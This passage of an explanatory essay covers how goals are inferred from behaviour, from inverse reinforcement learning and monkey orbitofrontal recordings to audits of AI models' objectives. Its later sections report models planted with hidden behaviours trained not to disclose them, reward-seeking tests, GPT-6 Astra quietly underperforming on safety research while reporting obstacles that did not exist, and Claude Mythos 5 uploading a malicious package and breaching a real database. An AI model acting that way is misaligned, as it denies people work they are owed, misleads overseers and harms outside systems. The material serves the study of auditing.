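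f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Suppose our only evidence is the agent's choices between a guaranteed apple and a guaranteed pear. We can't tell from those choices whether apples score 2 or 4. Either number will do if we just want to hand it the fruit it prefers, but we need to know which is right if we want to choose gambles on its behalf.

An agent that makes random mistakes can reveal more about its goals than one that never does. If an agent always picks the apple, we learn only that it scores the apple above the alternative. An agent that follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 picks the apple 73% of the time if it scores the apple 2 and the alternative 1, and 95% of the time if it scores them 4 and 1. We can infer the size of the difference from how often it makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the randomness.

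Some differences between rewards never affect which plan is best. Suppose the agent walks to an orchard and then leaves with an apple, and that it values a reward one step later at 0.9 times its size. Compare two reward functions:

| | Arriving in the orchard | Leaving with an apple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Shaped | 0.9 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 |

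On the shaped version, the agent enjoys arriving in the orchard and is sorry to leave. But the two adjustments cancel, so both versions rank the trip the same way against a trip for pears. This is an example of potential shaping, a change to the reward that does not alter which policies are best in any environment. For agents whose choices follow a particular kind of randomness in a known environment, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the only remaining ambiguities are potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations the agent has no chance of reaching.

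We can ignore shaping when planning trips for the agent, but if we want to know when it is happiest, the answer depends on which version we use. We therefore need to specify the purpose before calling an ambiguity harmless.

A harmless ambiguity can become serious in a new environment. Suppose action *a* has always yielded an apple half the time and a pear half the time. Its average value is 1.5 if the agent scores an apple 2 and a pear 1, but also if it scores an apple 0 and a pear 3. If the agent gets fruit only this way, we can't tell which fruit it prefers, even if we know exactly how much it values each action. If *a* then starts to yield an apple every time, its value becomes 2 under the first scoring and 0 under the second.

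Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever actions have different effects in the old and new environments, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can give those actions any values at all in the new one. The result assumes that rewards depend on what an action leads to, as they do with fruit. The ambiguity comes from missing evidence, because we could have offered the agent a sure apple from the start. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest collecting data from several environments.

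Rewards learned from real choices can also reflect people's beliefs and constraints, not only their goals. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, points out that this can happen when a model leaves out relevant facts. Someone might take the bus every day because they like it or because they don't know about a faster train. A model that assumes they like the bus could predict their journeys well until they find out about the train.

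Whether the reversed scores matter depends on how they are used. Anyone who uses Algorithm 2 to predict the agent will be right every time. But a machine built to maximise the scores −2 and −1 will supply pears. Copying the rule "pick the lowest" along with the scores would prevent this. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between gambles determine a reward except for shaping, rescaling by a positive number and changes in situations that can't arise. They don't allow multiplying by a negative number, because they assume that the agent prefers higher totals.

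### A list of answers

So far the rival algorithms have described one agent. Two agents could also share a complete policy but work so differently that only one of them seems to have goals. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981) describes a machine that can hold an hour's conversation by typed messages. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, and a huge team of programmers lists all the ones in which one side's contributions are sensible. When a person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types its next line.

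Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its answers is the programmers'. He compares it to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant. The same seems true of goals. A clever trap in one of his games shows what a grandmaster was trying to do, while Jones might not understand the trap.

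Block argues that the method extends to a robot with every behavioural capacity that people have, if we divide its sensory inputs finely enough into a finite number of types. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up every answer, are not enough for intelligence. He doesn't think intelligence requires one particular kind of processing, and he says we should still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but reasoned by different methods.

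In a small version for fruit, one action offers a *p*% chance of an apple and the other a *q*% chance of a pear, where *p* and *q* are whole numbers from 0 to 100. There are 101 × 101 × 2 = 20,402 possible offers, counting both ways of assigning the fruits to the actions. A table that lists Algorithm 1's choice for each offer has the same policy as Algorithm 1. But if we reduce the apple's score in Algorithm 1 from 2 to 0.5, about half of its choices change at once. To make the same change in the table, we would have to rewrite about half of its rows.

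If behaviour fixes goals, the table wants apples just as much as the agent running Algorithm 1. Dennett's account seems to support this, because "it takes the apple unless the pear is at least twice as likely" summarises all 20,402 rows in one sentence. Some behaviourists could still agree with Block that his own machine lacks intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the reason is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. That argument is harder to adapt to the fruit table, because we gave the table the same behaviour as an agent that does seem to want apples.

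On the view that goals are as indeterminate as the algorithm, whether the table wants apples depends on which algorithms fit it. If we restrict alignment maps so that only the lookup procedure fits, the table has no variable for how much it wants anything, so the claim that it wants apples is false. If we allow maps that can calculate the scores themselves, Algorithm 1 may fit too, which would make the claim indeterminate.

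Algorithm 1 might or might not meet Ku's criteria. It describes the table's choices much more briefly than the table does, and it makes those choices rational. But no part of the table stores a score, so a stricter account of implementation, such as Chalmers's, would exclude the algorithm.

People who look to meaning and generalisation have the clearest reason to deny that the table wants apples. None of its states represents how good an apple is. If we add a plum to the game, Algorithm 1 needs one new score to handle every offer that includes plums, while the table needs thousands of new rows. A table that already included plums would choose just as well, but the programmers would have to work out those choices beforehand.

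Block's machine challenges people who deny premise (3), because it suggests that having goals depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. But it doesn't support premise (4), which requires rival algorithms that fit the same system. The table and Algorithm 1 describe two different systems, which we could tell apart by opening them up.

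## Whether the brain holds a value signal

We invented the fruit-picking agents, so we could decide whether they stored a score for each fruit or only a strength for each action, but we have to find out what a real brain stores. If every good account of how an animal chooses includes a variable for what each option is worth, those accounts at least share something that could serve as a utility function. If some good accounts lack one, the utility function may only be an observer's summary of the animal's choices.

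### Recordings during choices between juices

Much of the evidence for a value variable comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from 931 cells there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. They inferred how much a monkey liked each juice from the trades it would accept. In one example, a monkey treated one unit of juice A as worth about 4.1 units of juice B, so it should prefer two units of A, worth about 8.2 units of B, to six units of B.

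Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three types of neuron from this experiment:

- The activity of "offer value" cells depends on the value of one of the juices on offer.
- The activity of "chosen value" cells depends on the value of whichever juice the monkey picks. Such a cell should respond about equally to one unit of A and four units of B.
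- The activity of "taste" cells depends on which juice the monkey picks.

These variables explained the activity better than the others the team tried, such as the total value of the two offers or the difference between them. The activity also didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to look to choose it. This is hard to reconcile with a brain that stores only the strengths of actions.

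In later experiments, cells in the region also responded to how long a monkey had to wait for the juice, how likely it was to arrive and how much effort it took to get. Male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the cells tracked the value implied by that trade.

Levy and Glimcher looked for a common scale in people. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2011), they deprived volunteers of food and water and had them make risky choices for different kinds of reward. In *The root of all value* (2012), they combined results from many brain-imaging studies and concluded that the main area representing values on a common scale is part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. A review, *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, describes an experiment in which activity there tracked how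 much people valued money, trinkets and snacks.

The imaging evidence is weaker than it looks. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that overlapping signals for different goods are consistent with a common scale but don't prove there is one. A small patch of brain could contain some neurons that respond to snacks and others that respond to money. Better rewards also attract more attention, so the signal might reflect how important an option is rather than how good it is. Punishments can separate the two, since a large loss is important but bad.

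### Choosing without values

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that brain activity correlates with value but doubt that the brain normally uses values to choose. By "value" they mean a single number for an item's worth that doesn't depend on the alternatives and is on the same scale for every kind of good. They think the brain can work out such numbers when it needs to, but seldom does.

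Economists can easily accept this. Milton Friedman compared people who choose consistently to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem likewise shows only that a consistent agent chooses as if it were maximising a utility function.

Hayden and Niv's main alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. The best-known version has two parts, an "actor" that chooses and a "critic" that learns what to expect. Suppose a monkey has two levers. The left one gives one drop of juice and the right one gives three, and at first the monkey presses them equally often.

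1. The critic learns what the situation yields on average, which is two drops. It doesn't learn a separate figure for each lever.
2. The monkey presses the right lever and gets three drops.
3. The critic compares this with what it expected. The difference, 3 − 2 = +1, is the prediction error.
4. Because the error is positive, the actor's tendency to press the right lever becomes stronger. Pressing the left lever would have given an error of 1 − 2 = −1 and weakened the tendency to press it.
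5. As the monkey presses the right lever more often, the critic's expectation rises towards three drops and the errors shrink towards zero.

The monkey ends up always pressing the right lever, although its brain never stored what either lever was worth. In Hayden and Niv's own example, four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops, and the final tendencies to choose them might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. Nobody could tell from those tendencies that the second action is better than the first, or that the last two are equally good.

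This account explains choosing without value more successfully than it explains learning without value. If one lever gave juice and the other gave nuts, the critic could average them only after something had put juice and nuts on the same scale. Hayden and Niv concede that such models require a common currency for rewards in this sense, but add that the scores need not have the consistency that economists expect of values.

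They also cite experiments in which people seem to learn which option to favour rather than what each option is worth. In one, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When later offered the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to pick the punishing one. If the rewarding option won £1 a quarter of the time and the punishing option lost £1 a quarter of the time, they would be choosing an average loss of 25p over an average gain of 25p. This makes sense if they had learned only to favour one option in each pair. A brain that scored each option relative to the other in its pair would make the same mistake, but those scores wouldn't be values on a common scale.

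A choice rule can also work without values. Under the "priority heuristic", a person compares two gambles on one feature, stops if that settles the choice, and otherwise moves on to the next feature. According to Hayden and Niv, this rule explains the choices Allais described, which no utility function can explain.

Even a system that never computes an overall value can contain signals that correlate with one. Potential homes for a swarm of bees differ in about 20 ways that matter, but each scout checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately. The scouts advertise the sites they like, and each site gains supporters until one wins. The number of supporters rises with a site's quality, although no bee has worked out the site's overall value.

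### Two readings of the same neurons

In an early experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, a monkey's neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv conclude that the neurons registered which reward the monkey preferred, so the comparison had already happened. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that neurons have a limited firing rate, so they scale their responses to the range of values on offer. Full adjustment seemed to take at least 10 to 20 trials, whereas a signal of pure preference should change as soon as the alternative does.

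Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, also found neurons whose response to a juice did not depend on the alternative. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this result but say most studies suggest the opposite. Both kinds of signal may exist. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* describes recordings from epilepsy patients who reported how much they valued various snacks. Activity at many brain sites rose with the value of the current snack, while responses at other sites in the orbitofrontal cortex depended on earlier snacks.

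Hayden and Niv also suggest that some "value" neurons really represent which option is present. Some neurons in the region become more active as value rises, others become less active, and most show no relation to it. If an experiment had only three options and the order of each neuron's responses to them, from weakest to strongest, were random, a third of the neurons would look like value neurons by chance. This is because two of the six possible orders match the order of value, either forwards or backwards. The share would be one in 12 with four options and about one in 1.8 million with ten. So the objection is strong against experiments with a few options but much weaker against ones that use many amounts of each juice.

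Stimulating orbitofrontal cortex gives better evidence than recording from it. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that a low current increased the value of individual offers to monkeys, while a high current made their choices more variable. In a follow-up, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa showed monkeys two offers in turn and used a much weaker current. Stimulation during the second offer made choices more variable but did not change how much of one juice the monkeys would trade for the other. Stimulation during the first offer did not make choices more variable. The monkeys could compare the offers only after seeing both, so the team concluded that the region helps compare them.

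These experiments make it hard to dismiss the activity as a by-product of choosing. But they don't show that the region works with values on a common scale, since disturbing a signal of relative preference could also make choices more variable.

Results from rodents conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, 2018) found that switching off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not affect rats' choices between goods. They had previously found the same for the outer part. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020) found that switching off the outer part severely disrupted mice's choices between juices. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, 2023) found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and part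 of the striatum, a deeper structure connected to it, to make economic choices.

### When goods have no common scale

*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) also raises a more basic objection to a universal scale. It argues that people can compare options only by a particular "covering value", such as how well someone teaches, and that no higher scale combines these values.

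In Walasek and Brown's example, a university has to choose between two job candidates. The first has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown deny that the first candidate's lead of 22 in h-index can outweigh the second's lead of 3 in teaching. If the selectors consider only these two people, they have to decide which covering value to use.

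Selectors could choose easily between some candidates without any exchange rate between research and teaching. If the h-indices were 62 and 61, most selectors would surely hire the better teacher, and they could do this by treating the candidates as equal in research and then comparing their teaching.

Walasek and Brown think people without a common scale have to rely on rankings, which can lead them in circles. Suppose someone compares flats two at a time and picks the one that wins on more features:

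| | Rent | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Flat 2 | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Flat 3 | Middle | Worst | Best |

Flat 2 beats Flat 1 on size and location, Flat 3 beats Flat 2 on rent and location, and Flat 1 beats Flat 3 on rent and size. No utility function fits these choices, because each flat would need a higher score than the one it beats, and that is impossible when the choices form a cycle.

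People aren't usually this inconsistent. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a study in which patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made circular choices between foods more often than other people. This suggests that the healthy region helps keep choices consistent, as a value scale would. Imaging also gives some evidence of exchange rates. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* itself mentions a study in which activity in the region tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces.

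Walasek and Brown acknowledge that it is hard to prove that no universal scale exists. They also leave out choices between gambles, which economists use to construct a utility function. If they are right about everyday choices, some preferences are still determinate by the agreement test, since a candidate who is better at both research and teaching is better on either covering value. But there would be no fact about how much better a candidate's research must be to make up for worse teaching.

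### Food the animal no longer wants

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal's choices depend on what it wants now. A monkey might learn that one object goes with peanuts, which it likes, and another with raisins, which it likes less. The experimenter then feeds it peanuts until it has had enough, and lets it choose between the objects again. If the monkey has only learned a tendency to take the first object, it will still take that object, since nothing has weakened the tendency. If it chooses by thinking of the food, it will switch to the other object.

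Barack (2025) explains in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* that after eating their fill of one food, healthy monkeys typically switch to an object paired with a different food, while monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex typically keep choosing the object paired with the food they have just eaten. The damaged monkeys can still learn which object goes with which food. In another experiment, researchers temporarily switched off parts of the region. Switching off the back part impaired later choices only when it was done before the monkey ate its fill, and switching off the front part impaired them only when it was done afterwards. The researchers concluded that the back part updates the food's value and the front part retrieves it.

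A learned tendency can't explain why healthy monkeys switch, because they haven't had a chance to learn that the first object now brings something they don't want. But switching doesn't require a common scale either. The monkey only needs to know which food each object brings and that it has had enough peanuts. Barack describes a rival theory that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the structure of a task, which includes what leads to what and has value as one component. The theory fits these results, though monkeys with extensive damage to the region can still keep track of hidden strategies in some tasks.

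### Planning and habit in one brain

The two-step task can detect planning from one choice to the next. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a version for people in 2011. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) used a version for rats. A rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. Port 1 opens the left water port with probability 80% and otherwise the right one. Port 2 does the reverse. One water port gives water with probability 80% and the other with probability 20%, and these probabilities swap without warning.

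If the right water port is currently the good one, Port 1 leads to water 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and Port 2 does so 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The most informative trials are those in which the rat chooses Port 1 but the right water port opens:

| How the rat chooses | If it gets water | If it gets none |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Switches to Port 2, which usually opens the right water port | Stays with Port 1, which usually avoids it |
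| Repeating what paid off | Stays | Switches |
| Repeating whatever it did | Stays | Stays |

Daw and colleagues found that people combined planning with a habit of repeating rewarded choices. Miller and colleagues found that rats combined planning with a tendency to repeat earlier choices, whether or not those choices had been rewarded. Adding a habit of repeating rewarded choices did not improve the team's model of the rats' behavior.

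The task also separates two possible uses of a value signal. The value of a choice port helps the rat choose, while the value of a water port helps it learn whether the port is better or worse than it expected. Miller and colleagues found that activity in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex tracked the values of the water ports but only weakly tracked those of the choice ports. When they silenced the region, the rats behaved like a simulated rat with impaired learning, not one with impaired choosing.

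Padoa-Schioppa has replied to similar evidence by arguing that values for learning differ from values for choice, and that the monkeys in the juice experiments had finished learning. Miller and colleagues note that animals often go on learning in such tasks even when they don't need to. The stimulation experiments support Padoa-Schioppa's view in monkeys, since the current affected the choice the monkey was making at the time. The two species may differ in this respect.

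A mixture makes it harder to say that a brain has one utility function. Suppose a rat's planning favours Port 2 by 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, but its tendency to repeat itself favours Port 1 by 0.5 on the same scale, so it chooses Port 1. We could say that it wants water and has a bias towards repetition, or that it wants water and likes repeating itself. Both accounts describe the same two processes and predict the same choice. Ku's method might select the second, because it makes more of the rat's choices rational.

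One experiment gives some reason to prefer the first. Ballesta and colleagues describe mice that repeated their last choice, or always licked on the same side, when researchers switched off their orbitofrontal cortex. If everything that influences a mouse's choices counts as something it wants, these mice suddenly acquired a stronger desire to lick on one side. It seems more natural to say that they wanted the same juices but had lost their usual way of choosing between them. On that view, a utility function should come from the planning process and leave out the habits. The planning process could have definite goals even if the whole animal doesn't have a single utility function, but leaving out the habits requires another assumption about what counts as wanting.

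### A test of the two accounts

More correlations between brain activity and value would not settle the dispute, because researchers infer value from choices, so anything that affects choices will correlate with it. Hayden and Niv therefore propose testing whether the signal is additive. If one picture predicts 0.1 ml of juice, a value signal should respond to two such pictures together about as it does to a different picture that predicts 0.2 ml. The animal must never have seen the pair before, or it could have learned a separate response to it. If the signal instead encoded each picture's identity, there would be no reason to expect a match. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test.

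They also suggest changing an animal's preference for an option without changing what the option is worth, such as by showing it to the animal repeatedly. A true value signal should then stay the same while the choices change. They cite evidence that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change after this kind of training. But a defender of value signals could say that the training made the animal value the option more, and this is hard to refute when choices are the only independent measure of value.

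The addition test avoids that problem, but if it uses only one juice, neurons that track the amount of liquid would pass it too. A better version would offer two different juices together and compare the response with the response to an amount of one juice that the monkey accepts as a fair trade for both. If one unit of A is worth 4.1 units of B and values simply add, then one unit of each should produce about the same response as 5.1 units of B, even though the pair contains much less liquid.

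## What an audit of a model's objectives can establish

Neuroscientists studying a monkey's choices can record only some of its cells, and they can't put its brain back into an earlier state and try again. People who audit an AI model can do much more. They can read every internal state, rerun the same moment hundreds of times with one detail changed, and retrain copies of the model to see what happens. But a finding such as "this assistant is trying to please its users" could be a claim about its behaviour, its training or its motive. Suppose the assistant praises people's business plans too much:

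| Type of finding | Example | Could it be indeterminate because several algorithms fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: what the model does or would do | It praises a bad plan more if the user claims to have written it | No, because the model has one policy however many algorithms fit it |
| Training: what produced the behaviour | Its training gave higher scores to flattering answers | No, because this is a fact about the past |
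| Motive: what objective the model represents inside | It represents the user's approval as the thing to bring about | Yes, if the algorithms disagree about what it represents |

Auditors can still be wrong about a model's behaviour and training, because they test only a sample of situations and developers' records may be incomplete. In those cases, a correct answer exists and the auditors have missed it.

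A finding about how models behave can help a company choose between them, even if the company doesn't know the models' goals. For example, CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take shortcuts such as looking up a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the chance of cheating was 78% for Grok and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5.

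### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers often test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an auditor can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each copy had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a particular country.

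The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many copies disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to disclose it, using either a milder or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing disclosure.

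The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool before submitting ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many fragments of plain text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did worse than the best tool. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the milder protection against confessing, but made little difference on models trained on conversations. One of them, which pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

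The auditor's findings also depended on the evidence it used. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester that mostly stages high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. The auditor identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 using chat alone. An audit that finds no hidden objective is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

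### Whether the answer key settles the objective

The trainers in these experiments know what they trained each model on, and they checked its behaviour afterwards with 50 scenarios designed to bring out the planted behaviour. They still can't tell from this what objective the model represents internally. "It flatters users" would be the correct answer for a flattering PRISM-4 whether the model is seeking the user's approval, has learned that PRISM-4 is a flatterer and is playing the part, or has just picked up a habit of using warm phrases. The second explanation seems especially plausible for the copies trained on documents about PRISM-4.

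The scoring also makes the auditor's job easier than it would be in practice, because a real auditor with ten guesses has no answer key to show which one is right.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, inspired the use of documents in AuditBench. An answer key about an objective has the same limitation as one about a behaviour. It records what the trainers intended or rewarded, and the model may have learned something else.

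*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. If we scored an audit of this agent against its training reward, the correct answer would be "it seeks the coin". An auditor who moved the coin, watched the agent run past it and reported that it didn't seek coins would be marked wrong.

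We could define a model's objective as whatever its training rewarded, much as some philosophers define the heart's function as whatever natural selection favoured it for. A model's objective would then be as definite as its training history. But we would have to say that the agent's objective is to get a coin it ignores, and knowing this objective would do little to help us predict what the agent does next.

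### Reporting a range of rewards

An audit can report a range of possible objectives instead of a single one. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that assigns probabilities to a range of reward functions and narrows the range as evidence comes in.

The method starts with a language model and a version of it trained to be less toxic. Both continue the same prompt, which gives a pair of texts, o⁺ from the less toxic version and o⁻ from the original. A fixed encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, φ(o), and the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, R(o) = θ · φ(o). The task is to infer the weights, θ. The method calculates the probability of preferring o⁺ to o⁻ with the Boltzmann model, using α instead of β as the measure of rationality.

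It gives each possible θ an initial plausibility, updates these plausibilities on a batch of pairs using Bayes' theorem, and starts the next batch from the result.

Suppose φ contains only the number of swear words and the number of insults, and that in every pair the less toxic text, o⁺, has one fewer of each. The weights (−2, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −2) all give o⁺ an advantage of 2, so we can't tell whether the model is avoiding swearing, insults or both. A pair that differs only by one swear word would help distinguish these weights, because the advantage would be 2, 1 or 0 respectively. This ambiguity comes from missing evidence, and the method is well suited to reducing it.

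Bou and colleagues measure progress by roughly how much the volume of plausible weights shrinks. This measure can be misleading. Suppose the plausible weights initially fill a square 10 units long and 10 wide. Pairs like the ones above determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so they might reduce the square to a strip 10 units long and 0.1 wide. The area has fallen from 100 to 1, but we still don't know whether the model penalizes swearing or insults. The method's approximation could hide this because it treats the uncertainty about each weight separately. Here it would give precise estimates of both weights, even though the pairs determine only their sum.

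Adding more pairs can't remove the ambiguity between rewards and planners, so the method fixes α in advance. The method's range therefore shows which rewards fit, given a particular account of how the model turns rewards into choices.

As a final check, the team retrained the original model using the average inferred reward. This reduced toxicity about as much as training with the toxicity classifier that had produced the less toxic version. The result is good evidence that the inferred reward works for reducing toxicity, but it falls well short of verifying "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve", the paper's larger aim, because many different rewards could have the same effect on toxic text.

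### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model might write good code because users want good code, or because it expects a grader to give good code a high score. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both motives produce the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two motives by changing what the model believes about the grader.

They train two copies of one model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language) while the model's developer prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The result is the grader gap:

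grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy's code − share in the second copy's code

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model with a fixed preference for comprehensions would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap. The developer's opposing preference matters because a model given information only about the grader might use comprehensions to be helpful, on the assumption that everyone likes them.

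The gap tended to grow during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The method also gave sensible results on models with a known disposition. One model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in how it was scored had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is stronger evidence about motive than watching the model's ordinary work, because it creates a situation where the two motives predict different code. But Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. They also point out that nobody knows the correct answer for a real model, so they checked the method on models they or others had trained to have a particular disposition.

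### Poor work on safety research

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported a problem that nobody had planted. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when helping with safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In the main experiment, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the code in each pair of tasks was technically identical, and OpenAI changed only the names, comments and documentation.

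The behavioural claim is therefore well supported. The same work got worse when its description changed, and that is true whichever algorithm Astra runs.

OpenAI looked for the reason partly by removing certain runs and measuring the gap again. IT之家 gives these figures:

| Runs included | Gap in items completed |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
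| Also without runs whose written reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last step links the poor work to ethical doubt, but it doesn't prove that doubt caused the poor work. Perhaps Astra recognised some tasks as similar to ones it had learned to refuse, and this produced both the doubts and the poor work. Removing every run with a doubt would then remove those tasks too, and the gap would shrink even if the doubts had no effect.

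Astra might do badly on safety research that looks dangerous, such as training a model to misbehave, either because it avoids dangerous-looking work or because it is holding back safety research. These motives predict different results on safety tasks that look harmless and capabilities tasks that look dangerous. If Astra is avoiding danger, it should do well on the safety tasks and badly on the capabilities tasks. If it is holding back safety research, it should do the reverse.

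The available evidence favours the explanation that Astra was avoiding danger. Where Astra expressed no doubts, it did almost as well on safety tasks as on capabilities tasks. Telling it to be careful widened the gap between the two by half. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research, although it couldn't exclude motives that Astra hadn't written down.

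People who accept that explanation can still disagree about how bad the behaviour is. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks Astra is merely uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break their rules. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replies that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help. Discomfort might explain why Astra did less, but not why it didn't tell the user.

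The training explanation is also incomplete. IT之家 reports that the gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one of the scoring systems used in that training scored quiet underperformance higher than either an open refusal or a full effort. When OpenAI subtracted one training dataset's changes to the weights from the finished model, the gap disappeared. But it couldn't confirm that either the scoring system or the dataset was the cause. Further experiments could find the cause, which they couldn't do for an indeterminate motive.

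### Attacks during security exercises

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a company's database.

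In its first report, in July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The main evidence was the models' repeated statements to that effect. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and attributed the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness instead. It also regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements.

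Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Calling a model reckless in this sense is close to a purely behavioural claim, since we can test it by making the harm more obvious and seeing whether the model continues. It leaves the motive open. Mythos 5 might have sincerely believed that everything was simulated, suspected that the targets were real and not cared, or simply tended to carry on with whatever it was already doing.

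Anthropic tested these possibilities by rerunning the model from chosen points in the record with the text altered:

| Change to the record | What the model did | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Added signs that the target was real, just before it committed to the upload | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of about 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) | Belief in a simulation wasn't all that kept it going |
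| Stated outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative | It wasn't indifferent to whether the target was real |
| Added a reminder of which systems were part of the task | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, but in 40% if it came three turns earlier | Its own recent activity helped to keep it going |

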